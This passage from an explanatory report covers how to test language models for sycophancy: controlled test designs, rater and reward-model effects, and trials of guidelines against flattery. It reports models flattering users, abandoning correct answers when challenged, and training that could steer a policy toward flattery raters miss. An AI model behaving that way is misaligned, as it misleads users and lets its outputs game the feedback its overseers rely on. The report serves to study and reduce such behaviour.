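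Each version needs several training runs, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance. With about 3,300 test messages per model and an agreement rate near 38%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.2 points before counting variation between runs. A single comparison could easily miss a real effect of three points.

A weaker option that takes fewer resources is to save a copy of the model at each stage and test every copy, as Yang and colleagues did. This shows when the behaviour appeared, but not whether a later stage would have produced it if the earlier one had not.

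### Testing a model for a suspected effect

Most useful tests change one thing and keep the rest fixed:

| Suspected effect | Stays the same | Changes | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering feedback | The poem or argument | The user says they wrote it, or that they didn't | Praise depends on the author |
| Giving in | The question and the model's correct first answer | The user says the answer seems wrong | The model drops the correct answer |
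| Taking the user's side | The dispute | Which party describes it | The model clears both |
| Rewarding confidence | The facts in the answer | Firm or hesitant wording | Wrong answers pass more often when firm |
| Persuading raters | The tasks and the time allowed | Answers from before or after training | Approval rises faster than accuracy |

The first two come from Sharma and colleagues, who found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged. The third is part of the social sycophancy benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, which has 1,591 disputes told from both sides. In some of those disputes nobody may be at fault, so clearing both parties is not always an error.

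A test of how raters respond to confidence needs both correct and incorrect answers, because preferring firm wording is reasonable when an answer is well supported but not when it is false. For the false answers, a developer could show raters 200 in hesitant wording and the same 200 in firm wording, with no rater seeing both versions of an answer. If raters approve 30% of the hesitant versions and 45% of the firm ones, the difference is about three standard errors. The developer can also run the same pairs through the reward model and compare the scores.

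Tests of how often a model agrees with users need to include true claims as well as false ones. Suppose one model endorses 95% of users' true claims and 20% of their false ones, while another endorses 60% and 10%. The second is less sycophantic by the usual measure, which counts only endorsements of false claims, but it also fails to endorse 40% of the true ones.

Testing only the finished model can reveal the behaviour but not its cause. Developers should therefore give the same test items to the raters, the reward model, and copies of the policy from before and after preference training. If raters favour confidently stated falsehoods, the reward model scores them higher, and the policy produces more of them after training, a rater effect is the most likely explanation. If the raters show no such preference, developers should first examine the example answers or the AI judges.

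### Telling raters to mark down flattery

OpenAI instructs its Project Lily contractors to steer ChatGPT away from sycophancy, but this instruction has not been shown to work. None of the studies described here randomly assigned raters to receive such an instruction and then trained models on their feedback.

The closest evidence comes from reward models rather than human raters. Sharma and colleagues gave the Claude 2 reward model an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. The responses this version selected were consistently less sycophantic than those the ordinary version selected. But on the hardest misconceptions, when selecting from 4,096 responses, the ordinary reward model still chose a sycophantic one about 75% of the time, and an ideal judge that always preferred the truth did so about 25% of the time. Even perfect ratings could not eliminate sycophancy on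 these misconceptions, because the model sometimes produced no truthful response.

People may respond to instructions less consistently than a reward model does. Anthropic's early raters favoured responses with dead links, although their guidelines said lying isn't helpful. Raters also cannot mark down flattery they don't notice. In the study by Chi and colleagues, most lay raters missed 40% of the endorsement that both trained raters had found.

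Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 60% of the time. After a new instruction, they recognise flattery in 60% of cases and always reject it there. In the other 40%, where the flattery is subtler, they choose as before. The agreeing answer now wins only 24% of comparisons overall, but subtle flattery still wins 60% of the time and keeps its score gap of 0.41. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds will penalise obvious flattery and keep rewarding subtle flattery, so training will move the policy towards the flattery that raters miss.

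A fair trial would randomly assign raters to the old or the new guideline and give both groups the same comparisons, including both true and false claims. The developer would train a model on each group's labels and have specialists grade both models without knowing which was which. Where raters see a summary of the user's past chats, as Cox reports that OpenAI's reviewers sometimes do, the trial could also hide the summary from half of them. User profiles made all 14 models more agreeable, and they may have the same effect on people. If the new guideline lowers agreement with true claims as much as with false ones, raters have only learned to prefer contradiction.
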